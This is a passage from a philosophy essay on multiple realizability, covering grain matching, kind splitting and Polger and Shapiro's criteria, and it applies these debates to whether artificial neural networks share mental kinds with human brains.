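All of this evidence is about mammals, much of it about primates. It doesn't cover Putnam's octopus, let alone a machine. In their 1999 article, Bechtel and Mundale limited their conclusion to living things and set aside artificial and alien minds as speculative.

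Sungsu Kim (2002), in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, objected that Bechtel and Mundale had made the wrong comparisons even among animals. People and macaques inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor, so similarities between those areas are expected and don't show whether a different structure could do the same job. Kim thought the relevant evidence comes from traits that evolved independently. If separate lineages evolved the same neural solution, that would count against multiple realization.

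### Same place, different wiring

Kenneth Aizawa, a philosopher who defends multiple realization, disputed Bechtel and Mundale's argument from brain mapping in a 2009 reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he said they assumed that if mental states were multiply realized, neuroscientists would have to map the brain without considering psychological functions, and comparisons between species would be useless. Aizawa rejected both assumptions. He also argued that psychological function played a different part in the vision studies they cited than Bechtel and Mundale supposed.

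He was right to reject the assumptions. Someone who suspects that two species use different structures to perform the same function has a good reason to compare them, and needs to know what that function is to do so.

Studies of brain damage raise a similar issue. Bechtel and Mundale wrote that researchers implicitly reject multiple realization among people when they expect damage to a given area to cause the same loss in everyone. Aizawa, in the blog post *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, answered that this shows only that the function is always in the same place. A tailpipe is always at the far end of a car's exhaust system, but it can be built in many ways. Likewise, V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, might perform the same function with differently wired neurons in different people.

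In the discussion below the post, the philosopher Pete Mandik objected that neuroscientists identify V1 by how its cells are organized as well as by its location, so tissue with a very different organization wouldn't count as V1. This is a fair reply as long as neuroscientists really do identify V1 partly by its organization. Another reader defended Bechtel and Mundale by saying that neuroscientists distinguish areas partly by what they do. Aizawa thought this was circular, because if a brain area is defined as the area that performs some function, it is no discovery that the function always belongs to that area.

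### Whether usefulness shows identity

Bechtel and Mundale also made an argument that doesn't depend on grain. Many philosophers had concluded from multiple realization that psychologists could ignore the brain, much as a programmer can ignore the chip. Bechtel and Mundale replied with cases in which psychologists had learned from neuroscience. In the early 1980s, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used studies of brain-damaged monkeys to distinguish two visual pathways. The "what" pathway processes an object's size, color, texture and shape. Monkeys with damage to part of the "where" pathway could no longer use a landmark to choose a location. Later research found many connections between the two pathways, so the division is less clean than it seemed. But Bechtel and Mundale doubted that anyone would have thought of the division from behavior alone.

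Their critics reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. If mental kinds are multiply realized, neuroscience is irrelevant to psychology.
2. Neuroscience is relevant to psychology.
3. So mental kinds are not multiply realized.

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) accepted the second premise and rejected the first. They imagined someone watching chess without knowing the rules. The pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they all move the same way. The clue is useful even though people can also play chess with coconuts in the sand. Similarly, facts about human brains can help psychologists discover what minds do, even if something other than a brain could do it too.

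Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, found an ambiguity in the argument. Philosophers who thought the physical details irrelevant were talking about minds in general, including those of robots and extraterrestrials. Neuroscience could be very useful for understanding animal minds without helping us understand these others. She also questioned whether the two pathways are an example of pure neuroscience informing psychology, because Ungerleider and Mishkin had used psychological evidence about vision from the start.

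The argument would also prove too much about artificial networks. McGrath and Russin think that networks can also help psychologists form and test hypotheses. If usefulness to psychology were evidence of a shared physical kind, the usefulness of networks would be evidence that they share a physical kind with people, regardless of what happens inside them. The point about grain still stands, because it doesn't depend on this argument.

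### Different structures for one job

Figdor's main evidence against a general match between functions and brain structures was *degeneracy*. Biologists use this word when structurally different elements perform the same function or yield the same output, as when different antibodies bind to the same target. In cognition, it means more than one brain structure can support a given function. The structures may belong to different people, to one person at different times, or to one person at a single time.

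In a 2002 example, Cathy Price and Karl Friston compared brain scans of healthy people doing tasks that involve meaning, such as naming pictures, with scans of patients with brain damage who did the same tasks equally well. The patients had damage in areas that were active in the healthy people, and entirely different areas were active in the patients. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in the healthy people was necessary for the tasks. Figdor also showed how averaging can hide such variation. In scans of 12 people doing a similar task, individuals had active areas that were missing from the group average.

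Bechtel and Mundale could reply that "equally well" is a coarse measure. Perhaps the patients named the pictures in a different way, and finer tests would reveal a mental difference matching the neural one. For example, some people who lack the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that normally connects the brain's two halves, had seemed psychologically normal until detailed testing revealed subtle abnormalities. But nobody can assume that such a difference exists in a given case before finding it.

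A reader can go from a printed word to its meaning directly or by way of its sound, and these may be two psychological functions rather than two realizations of one. To allow for this possibility, Figdor suggested counting a case as multiple realization only if different structures support the same strategy, or the same step of a strategy.

V3 and V3A, two areas that process visual signals after V1, are harder for Bechtel and Mundale to explain. In macaques, V3 is moderately sensitive to motion and V3A is not, while in humans it is the other way around. Researchers used the same grain for both species, comparing two areas and one simple function, but the function belongs to different areas. One reviewer of the human research suggested swapping the names so that the motion-sensitive area would be V3 in both species. The researchers declined because the layout of the visual scene in each area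 matched the original names.

Swapping the names would restore the one-to-one match, but only by giving function priority over the other criteria. A common grain therefore removes one bad reason for believing in multiple realization, but it doesn't guarantee an identity. Whether there is one depends on what researchers find. *The functional unity of special science kinds* (Weiskopf, 2011) also used early vision to argue that different mechanisms in different species converge on the same functional properties, and that nobody needs to invent coarse descriptions to get this result.

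### A description that leaves out the material

To apply grain matching to a network, someone has to say what a coarse description of a brain state would be. Aizawa (2007), in the blog post *What is "the grain problem"?*, thought this was much harder than it looks. Mental descriptions can easily go from coarse to fine, from vision to color vision to color vision with three types of receptor, but Aizawa couldn't find a matching series for the brain. "Brain cell, neuron, pyramidal cell" also goes from general to specific, but these categories don't correspond to kinds of seeing.

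Mandik suggested pairing seeing with neural processing beyond the retina, object identification with processing in the "what" pathway, and identification by color with processing in V4, an area on that pathway. Aizawa replied that Bechtel and Mundale needed descriptions that apply across species as different as humans and octopuses, and Mandik hadn't supplied any.

In the same discussion, Brandon Towl proposed a more promising candidate, an abstract property of a network of neurons. In the parts of the brain that control movement, many neurons jointly encode the direction of an intended movement. Their locations and connections vary a lot from person to person, but the activity of the whole group has stable statistical properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Patricia Churchland had suggested something similar in 1986. She expected theories to develop at a level between the physiology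 of single neurons and psychology, where very different brains might share a property.

State N in the image network is a pattern across many units, and state B in the person is a pattern across many neurons. Without mentioning cells, an identity theorist could describe both as a pattern of activity that separates cats from other things and is built up from simpler patterns through a series of connected stages. This description doesn't specify which unit or neuron does what, so a network still fits it after two units are exchanged. If networks A, B and C and all their checkpoints fit the description along with human brains, one identity replaces the 301 identities of the narrowest local reduction.

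Although networks share no ancestor with the brain, their hierarchy of stages is a poor example of the independent convergence Sungsu Kim wanted as evidence. McGrath and Russin note that engineers took inspiration for it from the visual system. A feature that appeared during training, without anyone designing it, would be a better example.

### The objection that function does all the work

McGrath and Russin argue that grain matching fails when it is extended to artificial networks. Bechtel and Mundale had shown that neuroscientists use both anatomy and function to identify brain areas. An artificial network has no cortex, cell layers or anatomical position, so a type of area that includes part of a network can't be defined by anatomy. On their view, that leaves function as the only criterion. A prefrontal cortex, for example, would be anything that carries out executive function, the control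 of thought and action. McGrath and Russin think that calling part of a network its "prefrontal cortex" may be useful to researchers but is too weak a basis for an identity theory.

They add that even if everyone accepted the stretched notion, it wouldn't get rid of multiple realization. Executive function would have a single realizer, activity in the prefrontal cortex. But "prefrontal cortex" would apply to brain tissue, silicon circuits and perhaps alien substances, so the prefrontal cortex itself would be multiply realized. The identity theorist's victory would be "pyrrhic", because a brain state would have become the abstract, functionally defined state that Putnam and Fodor had recommended.

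The objection succeeds against anyone who identifies brain areas by function alone, and it generalizes Aizawa's complaint about the circle. But there are options besides anatomy and function. A description can leave out the material and still specify what parts a system has, how they connect and how their activity changes over time. The table below gives five descriptions, from coarse to fine, of the state by which a system recognizes cats. It includes the person, the image network, a network whose later layers send signals back to earlier ones, and the long list of photographs with their labels.

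| Description of the state | Person | Image network | Network with feedback | List of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Role only:* cat pictures cause it, and it leads to the answer "cat" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Stages:* it also is a pattern that connected stages build up from simpler patterns | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Feedback:* later stages also send signals back to earlier ones | Yes | No | Yes | No |
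| *Pulses:* the elements also communicate by brief pulses | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Living cells:* the elements are also cells that exchange ions and chemicals | Yes | No | No | No |

McGrath and Russin's objection applies to the role-only description but not to the stages description, because a system can have the role without the stages. A long enough list, for example, gives the right answers but has no stages. Engineers can also check whether a system builds up patterns in stages without knowing what it recognizes. So "recognizing a cat is having such a pattern" could turn out to be false, unlike "recognizing a cat is being in the state that does the recognizing." Someone who defines recognition by the role alone has to count the list as recognizing cats, but an identity theorist who requires stages does not.

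McGrath and Russin's point about multiple realization still applies, because both neurons and transistors can form stages. This alone does little harm to identity theory, since the temperature of a gas is a physical property even though it has many realizers. The identity theorist needs one physical kind that includes both B and N, and that kind can have further realizers.

A drawback for the theory, however, is that the state is no longer a *brain* state in any ordinary sense. A functionalist can also add the steps between the picture and the answer to the required role, so that only systems with stages have it. The two sides would then classify every system in the table the same way and disagree mainly about whether what these systems share is physical or an organization independent of any medium.

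A more detailed description doesn't solve the problem either. Felleman and van Essen found that about a third of the possible connections between visual areas exist, and that most of these run in both directions, so the feedback description fits real brains better than the stages description. But it excludes the ordinary image network. Suppose this network and a person made the same judgments about cats, including the same mistakes. An identity theorist who insists on feedback would have to say that the network doesn't recognize cats, or admit that recognition is multiply realized.

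### Choosing a grain

So far, an enthusiast can choose the stages description because it includes the network, and a skeptic can choose a description in terms of living cells because it excludes the network. Figdor saw that this freedom makes the debate trivial. Visual areas in humans and macaques are both "smaller than a bread box", but nobody thinks this shared property explains vision. If any shared property is enough to make two states the same type, the identity theory can't be refuted, and if any physical difference is enough to make them different types, multiple realization can't be refuted either.

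Bechtel and Mundale answered that the grain depends on the purpose of the comparison. They thought that neuroscientists use broad categories because these let them predict what damage to an area will do in other individuals and species. The same purpose has to guide the description of both mind and brain. The psychologist Richard Henson, whom Figdor discusses, proposed starting from the level at which functions and structures would match one-to-one, and treating that match as a working hypothesis to see how much progress it allows.

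Both proposals rule out choosing a grain after seeing which systems it includes. But different purposes can still favor different grains, and more than one choice can be right. An anesthetist who wants to know which drugs stop people from recognizing things needs the description in terms of living cells, and her findings won't apply to a chip. A vision scientist who wants to predict which pictures people will mistake for cats may need only the description in terms of stages.

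An identity theorist still has to say which of these physical kinds recognition is. Since recognition is a mental kind, the relevant purpose should be the psychologist's. A physical detail belongs in the description if changing it changes what psychologists are trying to explain. For example, researchers could interfere with feedback in participants' visual systems while the participants sort briefly flashed pictures. If the participants sorted at the same speed and made the same errors as before, feedback wouldn't belong in the description of that ability.

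The description also has to be specific enough to support predictions. "Stages" as used here is probably too vague, since it could cover many kinds of processing with little else in common. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has proposed a particular mechanism that brains and image networks may share, and Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have proposed a standard for mapping the parts of one onto the parts of the other.

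The answer may differ even between abilities with the same name. People also recognize a cat half hidden behind a curtain, helped by what they expect to find in the room. If they needed feedback for this but not for sorting flashed pictures, the ordinary image network would share one of these abilities with us and lack the other. Psychologists would then have a reason to stop treating cat recognition as a single kind.

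## Dividing one mental kind into several (1992–2011)

Jaegwon Kim thought psychologists had a much more general reason to split their kinds. His restricted laws pair pain with one physical state in humans and another in Martians, but the word "pain" appears in both laws. Later in the same 1992 article, Kim argued that if the physical states are different, "pain", like "jade", does not name a scientific kind.

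### Jade

People use the name "jade" for two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. In Kim's example both are green, so "jade is green" is true. But suppose geologists checked their records and found that all the millions of samples they had examined were jadeite. They would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none that nephrite is, even though every sample was green jade.

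Philosophers call a generalization *projectible* if seeing that it holds in some cases is a reason to expect it to hold in the next one. "Jade is green" is not projectible, and Kim took projectibility to be a mark of a scientific law. He used this to explain Fodor's claim that a mixed list joined by "or" is not a kind. If evidence about one item on such a list were also evidence about the others, evidence would be far too easy to get. For example, every green emerald is a case of "everything that is either an emerald or an undiscovered beetle is green." If emeralds confirmed that statement, they would be evidence that undiscovered beetles are green. Some lists joined by "or" do describe a single kind, though. Every emerald is either African or not African, but emeralds from different continents are alike in the ways that matter.

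Kim then used this point against Fodor. Pain occurs exactly when one of its realizers does, so Kim asked why pain should be fit for laws if the list of its realizers is not.

He also gave a more direct argument:

1. Things belong to one scientific kind to the extent that they have similar causal powers.
2. When a physical state realizes a mental state on some occasion, the mental state has the same causal powers as the physical state on that occasion.
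3. The states that realize pain in different types of creature have different causal powers.
4. So pains in different types of creature belong to different scientific kinds.

Few physicalists will deny the second step, because they would have to say that mental states have powers that nothing physical accounts for. The third step is weaker than it looks, because "different" can mean different in some respects or in nearly all. Oak and pine have different causal powers, but both burn, float and rot, and what a carpenter learns about one often applies to the other. Kim's conclusion follows only if the realizers have little in common that matters to psychologists. He took that premise from his opponents, who had insisted that the realizers of pain vary widely, but no one has to accept it for brains and networks without comparing them.

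### Shapiro's dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro reached a similar conclusion in "Multiple Realizations" (2000) by asking what makes two realizations different. His example was the corkscrew. Two corkscrews that differ only in color are not two realizations, because color has nothing to do with removing corks. The same goes for steel and aluminum, if both are strong enough. But a waiter's corkscrew and a winged one pull the cork by different mechanical means, so they are better candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the dilemma he built on this, which runs roughly as follows:

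1. Take two things that do the same job, and find the properties by which each does it.
2. If those properties are the same, there is only one realization, whatever other differences there are.
3. If they are mostly different, few laws or none will be true of both things, beyond the fact that they do the job.
4. Scientists group things into a kind in order to find such laws. So in the second case they have no good reason to treat the two as one kind.

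Shapiro called the laws that remain in the second case "numbingly dull". For example, all mousetraps can catch mice, and both camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects let animals see.

Two copies of a network on different makers' chips fall under the second step, since the difference in chips matters no more than the metal a corkscrew is made of. A person and an image network may fall under the third. If they share only the ability to tell cats from teapots, "cat recognition" is an uninteresting kind. The dilemma is less decisive for cases in between. Two systems might share half of the properties that matter, and several interesting laws could then hold of both, even though they work in partly different ways.

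In *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, Rosenberg (2001) argued that living things would nearly always end up with different realizers for the same function. Natural selection favors a structure for its effects, so it can't distinguish between two structures with the same effects. Competitors also keep changing the problem each organism has to solve. Biologists could once say that all genes are made of DNA, but then they found viruses with genes made of RNA. Rosenberg added prions, proteins that pass on their shape without any DNA or RNA. Training a network is like selection because engineers measure the error at the network's output, so they have no guarantee that a network with the right answers reaches them as a brain does.

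Shapiro still saw a use for broad functional kinds, since biologists who compare a camera eye with a compound eye learn which features of each matter for seeing. Rosenberg replied that this makes "eye" a heading for things that need explaining, while Fodor and his allies wanted kinds that could be used to explain things. In the same way, "memory" could be a good heading for research that compares people with artificial networks, even if no finding about one held for the other.

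### Differences that turn up later

Mark Couch pointed out in 2004 that critics of a claimed case of multiple realization can deny either that the physical states differ or that the function is the same. For Putnam's example of the octopus eye, he argued that the function differs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Couch noted that octopus and primate eyes have different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing, so they respond to different light and at different speeds. He observed that psychologists who learn of a physical difference tend to look for a functional one, and in this case it was easy to find.

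Nick Zangwill had made a broader version of the complaint in 1992, arguing that species differ so much in their senses and movements that their mental states have different causes and effects unless described very crudely. He concluded that multiple realization across species had "never been proven". An image network is a more extreme case than any animal, since it takes in only pictures and produces only scores.

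Couch and Zangwill are right that similar isn't the same as identical. But if any difference in function were enough to divide a mental kind, two people with different reaction times couldn't share a mental kind. Couch and Zangwill need some way to tell which differences divide a kind.

In *An ideal solution to disputes about multiply realized kinds* (2008), Klein notes that materials scientists call both steel and glass brittle in some conditions, but few of their discoveries about brittle steel hold for brittle glass. Brittleness in general therefore seems, like jade, not to be a single scientific kind. Klein argues that such general words can still be useful because they often describe an idealized model, which can explain a good deal without being exactly true of anything, as a frictionless slope does in physics. A psychologist could use "memory" in this way for both people and networks,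 as long as she didn't expect a detailed finding about one to hold for the other.

### How memory became several kinds

Psychologists long assumed that memory was a single faculty. In 1957, William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient known as H.M. Surgeons had removed his hippocampus on both sides of the brain to stop life-threatening seizures. He could still read and write, remember much of his childhood and learn new skills, and his IQ had, if anything, gone up. But he could no longer retain new facts or events. Researchers concluded that *declarative* memory, for facts and events, has a different mechanism from *procedural* memory, for skills. Others had drawn this distinction before the operation, but his case seemed to remove any doubt about it.

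Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, laid out the reasoning behind this:

1. Brain damage can disrupt either form of memory without the other.
2. So the two have different realizers.
3. A natural kind has only one realizer. If there are two, there are really two kinds.
4. So declarative and procedural memory are two kinds.

The third step would let neuroscientists divide psychological kinds on their own, but Craver showed that it is false as it stands. Either kidney can fail without the other, but nobody thinks the left and right kidneys do different kinds of filtering. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran had used similar reasoning to argue that the self is an illusion, because one brain system recognizes objects and another guides the hand towards them. Craver resisted that conclusion because he thought scientists are willing to split a kind only if the two halves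 also differ in how they arise or in what they do. The two forms of memory pass this test. People form declarative memories when they learn facts or live through events, and draw on them in conversation, whereas they acquire procedural memories by doing things. Procedural memory also appears earlier, both in childhood and in evolution.

Aizawa and Gillett (2011), in *The autonomy of psychology in the age of neuroscience*, used the example of memory to argue against the idea that scientists always "eliminate and split", replacing a kind with two new ones as soon as they find two realizers for it. Damage at two places in the brain might affect two copies of one structure, like the left and right eyes. Even if the structures are different, they could be two realizers of one psychological kind. In the case of memory, psychological differences between remembering facts and remembering skills helped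 to justify the split. In other cases scientists keep the kind and record the variation as individual differences, as they do with small variations in the eye's pigments among people with normal color vision. They may also ignore a physical difference if it doesn't affect the ability they are studying. Aizawa and Gillett concluded that scientists choose among these responses partly according to the needs of psychological theory.

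This fits the history better than a rule that two realizers always make two kinds. The H.M. case is an imperfect precedent for networks, however, because his doctors compared two abilities in one person, not one ability in two systems. The split in memory also doesn't follow the differences between species, since sea slugs have a procedural form of memory too. John Bickle has argued that flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecules to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. When experimenters altered a single protein in the chain, the animals could remember things briefly but not for long. Aizawa replied that the proteins vary between species. Even so, a finding about memory in flies turned out to be a useful guide to memory in mice, although their brains look very different.

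### Different parts, same whole

Carl Gillett objected in 2003 that Shapiro's account of realization was wrong. On what Gillett called the *flat* view, a state and its realizer belong to the same individual, and the realizer has the powers that define the state. On his own *dimensioned* view, many properties of a thing's parts together realize one property of the whole, and no part needs to have the whole's powers.

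Aizawa and Gillett illustrate this with polar molecules, which carry more negative charge on one side than on the other. Water is polar because of the way its one oxygen and two hydrogen atoms attract electrons and the angle between their bonds. Hydrogen fluoride is polar because of its one hydrogen and one fluorine atom. So parts can differ, even in ways that matter causally, without the wholes differing in kind. In 2013 Aizawa added cases in which one difference compensates for another. A unit in one network might receive an input of 2 through a weight of 3, and a unit in another network an input of 3 through a weight of 2. Each input adds 6 to its unit's sum.

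In *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization* (2008), Polger and Shapiro replied that Gillett had changed the meaning of "realization". Philosophers had introduced the term to explain how a physical thing can play a functional role, but Gillett used it for almost any way in which a whole depends on its parts, such as the way a diamond's hardness depends on its carbon atoms. On the flat view, the atoms can't realize hardness because no single atom has the powers that make a diamond hard, so using them as a counterexample to that view begs the question. In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett likewise argued that metaphysical arguments ruling out multiple realization beg the question.

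Much of this dispute is about a word. Whatever we call the relation, different parts can make wholes that are alike in some respect, and that likeness can support laws worth knowing. A chemist who knows only that water and hydrogen fluoride are polar can predict that the molecules of both will tend to line up in an electric field. But polarity is a poor guide to much else about them, since hydrogen fluoride boils at about 20°C and water at 100°C. Whether to put two things in one kind depends on how many such predictions succeed.

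### Testing what carries over

For all their differences, these philosophers mostly judge a kind by what people can learn about some members from others. This suggests a test for a network state that has the same basic role as a human one:

1. List what psychologists have found out about the human state.
2. Cross out anything that was used to pick out the network state in the first place, because it is bound to carry over.
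3. Check whether each remaining generalization holds for the network.
4. Split the kind if few of them do.

The second step excludes Shapiro's dull laws. Researchers should also finish the list before testing, so that neither enthusiasts nor skeptics can choose the items that suit them.

In the following illustration, the generalizations about people are real, but the network and its results are invented. The human state is the recall of a fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Engineers have trained a network on written sentences, and when someone asks it for Australia's capital, a certain pattern of activity raises the network's score for "Canberra".

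| What is true of people | Test on the network | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| They can often recall a fact after meeting it once | Include a fact once in the training sentences | Fails: the network needs hundreds of repetitions |
| They can use the fact in tasks unlike the one in which they learned it | Ask for a story set in Australia's capital | Holds |
| New memories are easy to disrupt and later become stable | Train on other material soon after the fact, or much later | Fails: old and new facts are equally easy to disrupt |
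| Some brain damage prevents them from retaining new facts but not new skills | Disable groups of units, then train on new facts and new skills | Fails: whatever impairs one impairs the other |
| The same damage spares many old memories | Disable the same units and ask about old facts | Fails: old facts disappear too |

Only one of the five generalizations carries over to the network, so psychologists should put its state in a different kind from human recall. If four had carried over, they would have had good reason to keep both in one kind. They could also have expected further findings to carry over, such as the finding that people remember a fact better after they practice recalling it.

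The rows shouldn't all be given equal weight. The last two both come from patients like H.M. and may reflect a single fact about the hippocampus, so they shouldn't count as two independent failures. The one success is close to part of what we mean by knowing a fact, so it is weaker evidence than a surprising match would be. A match can also be a coincidence, like the shared color of jadeite and nephrite. The best evidence for a shared kind would be researchers using the human findings to correctly predict something new about the network.

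There is no exact number at which a kind has to split. If two or three out of five generalizations hold, a researcher would do better to report which ones than to insist on one kind or two.

### What happens to the old word

After splitting a mental kind, theorists still have to decide what to do with the original word. They have three main options, each with a different consequence for the sentence "the network remembers that Canberra is the capital."

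The word "remember" may come to apply only to brains. People once called whales fish, but biologists now use "fish" only for other animals. If the meaning of "remember" is narrowed in the same way, it is false to say that the network remembers, however well it answers questions about Canberra.

Both halves may instead keep the word with a qualifier, as happened with declarative and procedural memory. Then "the network has network memory of the fact" is true, while the original sentence is ambiguous until someone adds the qualifier. Proposals to credit language models with "quasi-beliefs" work this way. A qualifier alone doesn't show whether the two things still share a kind, since a polar bear is a bear but a sea horse isn't a horse. Aizawa and Gillett mention that scientists could add two narrower kinds and keep the general one. The general kind would then still have two realizers, so splitting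 rescues type identity only if scientists drop the general kind.

Finally, scientists may retire the word. Doctors used to diagnose dropsy, a swelling of the body, but now they diagnose its cause, such as heart failure or kidney disease. If psychologists retired "remember" in the same way, they would stop using it for people too and would describe the person and the network with two new terms, though everybody else could still say that they remember things.

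The test doesn't determine which of these outcomes to choose. In the illustration, the network stores facts and uses them in new tasks. A qualified term would record this, whereas reserving the word for brains would hide it. But readers may drop the qualifier and again expect what they know about people to be true of the network.

Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith objected to Kim that any such division does away with the mental. If pains in different species have nothing in common, they argued, there is no such thing as pain, only several things that we call by one name. Kim admitted that in a sense this was right about pain in general. One could keep general pain as a physical kind defined by a list, but anyone who disliked such kinds would have to accept that the concept of pain doesn't correspond to a single property. But he denied that pains themselves would disappear. Human pain and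 Martian pain would remain, each with its own psychology. Pain in general would be like tables or jade, which exist even though they aren't scientific kinds and there are no laws about them as such.

This answer works well for people, since splitting a mental kind between humans and networks leaves human psychology intact. It is less helpful to someone who thinks that a network has mental states, because if the old word applies only to brains, the network no longer counts as having the state in question. The answer also works only if the splitting doesn't continue down to individual people, which was also the worry about Kim's restricted laws. The carry-over test doesn't split kinds that far, because most of what psychologists learn from one group of people holds for others.

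Kim also considered the objection that this leaves out the obvious thing pains have in common, which is that they hurt. He thought that people who hold this view would reject the reduction of pain even if a single brain state accompanied it in every creature, so the number of physical kinds is not the main issue for them.

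## Polger and Shapiro's test and the restriction to behavior (2012–2018)

In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro explained what follows if two things do the same job by different means, but he didn't give a full test for deciding whether they do. He developed one with Thomas Polger, first in a 2012 paper and then in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). The book starts from the fact that philosophers use multiple realization as an objection to the identity theory, so a case should count only if it would at least pose a problem for that theory. Most variation in nature wouldn't. *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* gives the example of two crows whose wings have different numbers of feathers. That difference doesn't mean the crows have two ways of realizing a wing.

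According to Polger and Shapiro's first formulation, the Basic Recipe, a function has multiple realizers exactly when at least two systems perform it in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even this rough version excludes one popular kind of evidence, that two systems behave alike in the same circumstances, because different psychological functions may produce the behavior.

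### Four conditions

The Official Recipe makes "same" and "different" more precise by comparing two classifications. One sorts things by function, as psychologists do, and the other sorts them by mechanism, as neuroscientists do. Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if they meet four conditions:

1. *Sameness:* the first classification puts A and B in one kind.
2. *Difference:* the second classification puts them in different kinds.
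3. *Relevance:* the features that separate A from B in the second classification are among those that qualify both for their shared kind in the first.
4. *More than individual variation:* the difference between the mechanisms is distinct from the differences that the first classification allows among members of one kind.

Relevance is the hardest of these to grasp. Godman explains it with watches in her review of *The Multiple Realization Book*. A mechanical watch gets its energy from winding, and a part called an escapement controls its movement. A quartz watch runs on a battery, and a vibrating crystal controls its movement. Watchmakers classify the two differently because of these features, but the same features also enable each watch to tell the time. Polger and Shapiro call such things "differently the same".

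The following pairs show how each condition can fail:

| Pair | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A watch and an hourglass | Fails sameness | An hourglass isn't enough like a watch |
| A human eye and an octopus eye | Fails difference | Both are camera eyes and work by the same mechanism |
| Two waiter's corkscrews, one red and one blue | Fails relevance | Color has nothing to do with pulling corks |
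| Two waiter's corkscrews with slightly different handle lengths | Fails the fourth condition | Length matters for pulling corks, but small differences are normal within one design |
| A mechanical watch and a quartz watch | Passes | They tell the time by different mechanisms |
| A camera eye and an insect's compound eye | Passes | They form images by different mechanisms |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Polger and Shapiro rejected the last pair in 2012. They thought then that the two eyes do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, but do different things when described finely, because they respond to different wavelengths. So applying the conditions still requires choosing a grain of description. The fourth condition was also stricter in 2012, when it required the difference between the mechanisms to be *greater* than the individual differences in function. Those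 two amounts seem hard to compare, so "distinct" is an improvement, though it is vague.

Kenneth Aizawa questioned the logic of the test in a discussion below Polger and Shapiro's online summary of their book. They had introduced the four conditions with "if", which makes them jointly sufficient for multiple realization. Yet they often rejected a case for failing just one, which makes sense only if each condition is necessary. Shapiro replied that they had meant the conditions to be jointly sufficient, and that he would also call each one necessary, though Polger might not be so bold. In a later joint reply, the two called the conditions necessary and sufficient for being *evidence* of multiple realization, and left room for further conditions. A skeptic who dismisses a network for failing one condition assumes that each is necessary, while a functionalist who accepts a network for meeting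 all four assumes that they are jointly sufficient.

### Rewired ferrets and color vision

A striking candidate for multiple realization comes from surgery on developing ferrets. In work published in 2000, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues redirected signals from the right half of the visual field to a relay station that feeds the auditory cortex. In *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, Fang quotes the book's description of how visual and auditory cortex normally differ. Visual cortex has columns of cells tuned to lines at particular angles and a two-dimensional map of the retina, while auditory cortex has no such columns and its map has only one dimension.

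The experimenters trained the ferrets to respond one way to a sound and another way to a light. When a light appeared in the right visual field, the ferrets gave the response for light. They could also detect patterns of stripes, so they seemed to be seeing with their auditory cortex.

Polger and Shapiro rejected the case for two reasons. First, the rewired ferrets missed faint or narrow stripes that normal ferrets detected, so their visual function wasn't the same. Second, their auditory cortex had come to resemble visual cortex. It had developed columns of cells tuned to angles, although the pinwheel patterns these cells form were only a quarter as dense as in normal visual cortex. Levin (2016), in her review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, reports that they concluded the ferrets' sight was as close to normal as their auditory cortex was to visual cortex in structure.

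The first reason is weak. Godman objected that psychologists couldn't study working memory if everyone had to perform identically to share a psychological kind. Fang pointed out that an old or shortsighted ferret can still see, even though it also misses faint stripes. The fourth condition itself assumes that members of a kind can differ.

The second reason is better. Fang replied that the rewired cortex is a third kind, because it lies between visual and auditory cortex on measures such as how tightly its cells cluster. If it were close enough to visual cortex to share a kind with it, he argued, it would also be close enough to auditory cortex, and all three would be one kind. But something can lie between two others on one measure without being equally like both. The features that matter are those that help an animal see, such as cells tuned to angles, which the rewired cortex has and normal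 auditory cortex lacks.

Aizawa and Gillett use the example of human color vision. People with normal color vision have three types of cone cell, but the light-sensitive proteins in these cells, called opsins, naturally vary slightly from person to person. One kind of vision therefore seems to have several realizers. Polger and Shapiro replied that the opsins fail the fourth condition, because the differences among them are not distinct from individual differences in normal color vision. For example, two colors may match for one person but look slightly different to someone whose opsin responds best to a longer wavelength. This reply works only if the chemical differences affect what people see. If two opsins led to exactly the same color judgments, Polger and Shapiro would need to show that the chemical difference was irrelevant or too small to count as a difference in kind.

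Aizawa also thought the ferrets were an unrepresentative example, since ferrets hadn't evolved to cope with this kind of surgery. He suggested looking at changes that every animal has to cope with. For example, when people move their heads, a reflex turns their eyes to keep the image steady, and it keeps working from infancy to adulthood although the head grows. Polger and Shapiro answered that they didn't think anyone had taken this sort of variation to block a reduction, so they don't call it multiple realization.

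### Artificial minds

Polger and Shapiro discuss artificial intelligence as possible evidence that minds *could* have other realizers, even if nobody has found an actual case. Many philosophers think that imagination is enough to show this possibility. Richard Fumerton wrote in 2007 that anyone who had watched enough *Star Trek* would realize that a creature with a radically different brain might share our mental states. Polger and Shapiro replied that "stories about Commander Data are not data", referring to an android in the series. In *Evidence and Modality*, they explain that they know of no way to learn what is possible that bypasses evidence about the actual world. They think that multiple realization should be harder to show possible if there are no actual cases.

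The history of chemistry supports them. Before chemists knew what water was made of, anyone could imagine that it was made of something other than hydrogen and oxygen, but this was no evidence that such water could exist. People could likewise imagine thinking machines whether or not minds can have other realizers, so imagining them is little evidence either way.

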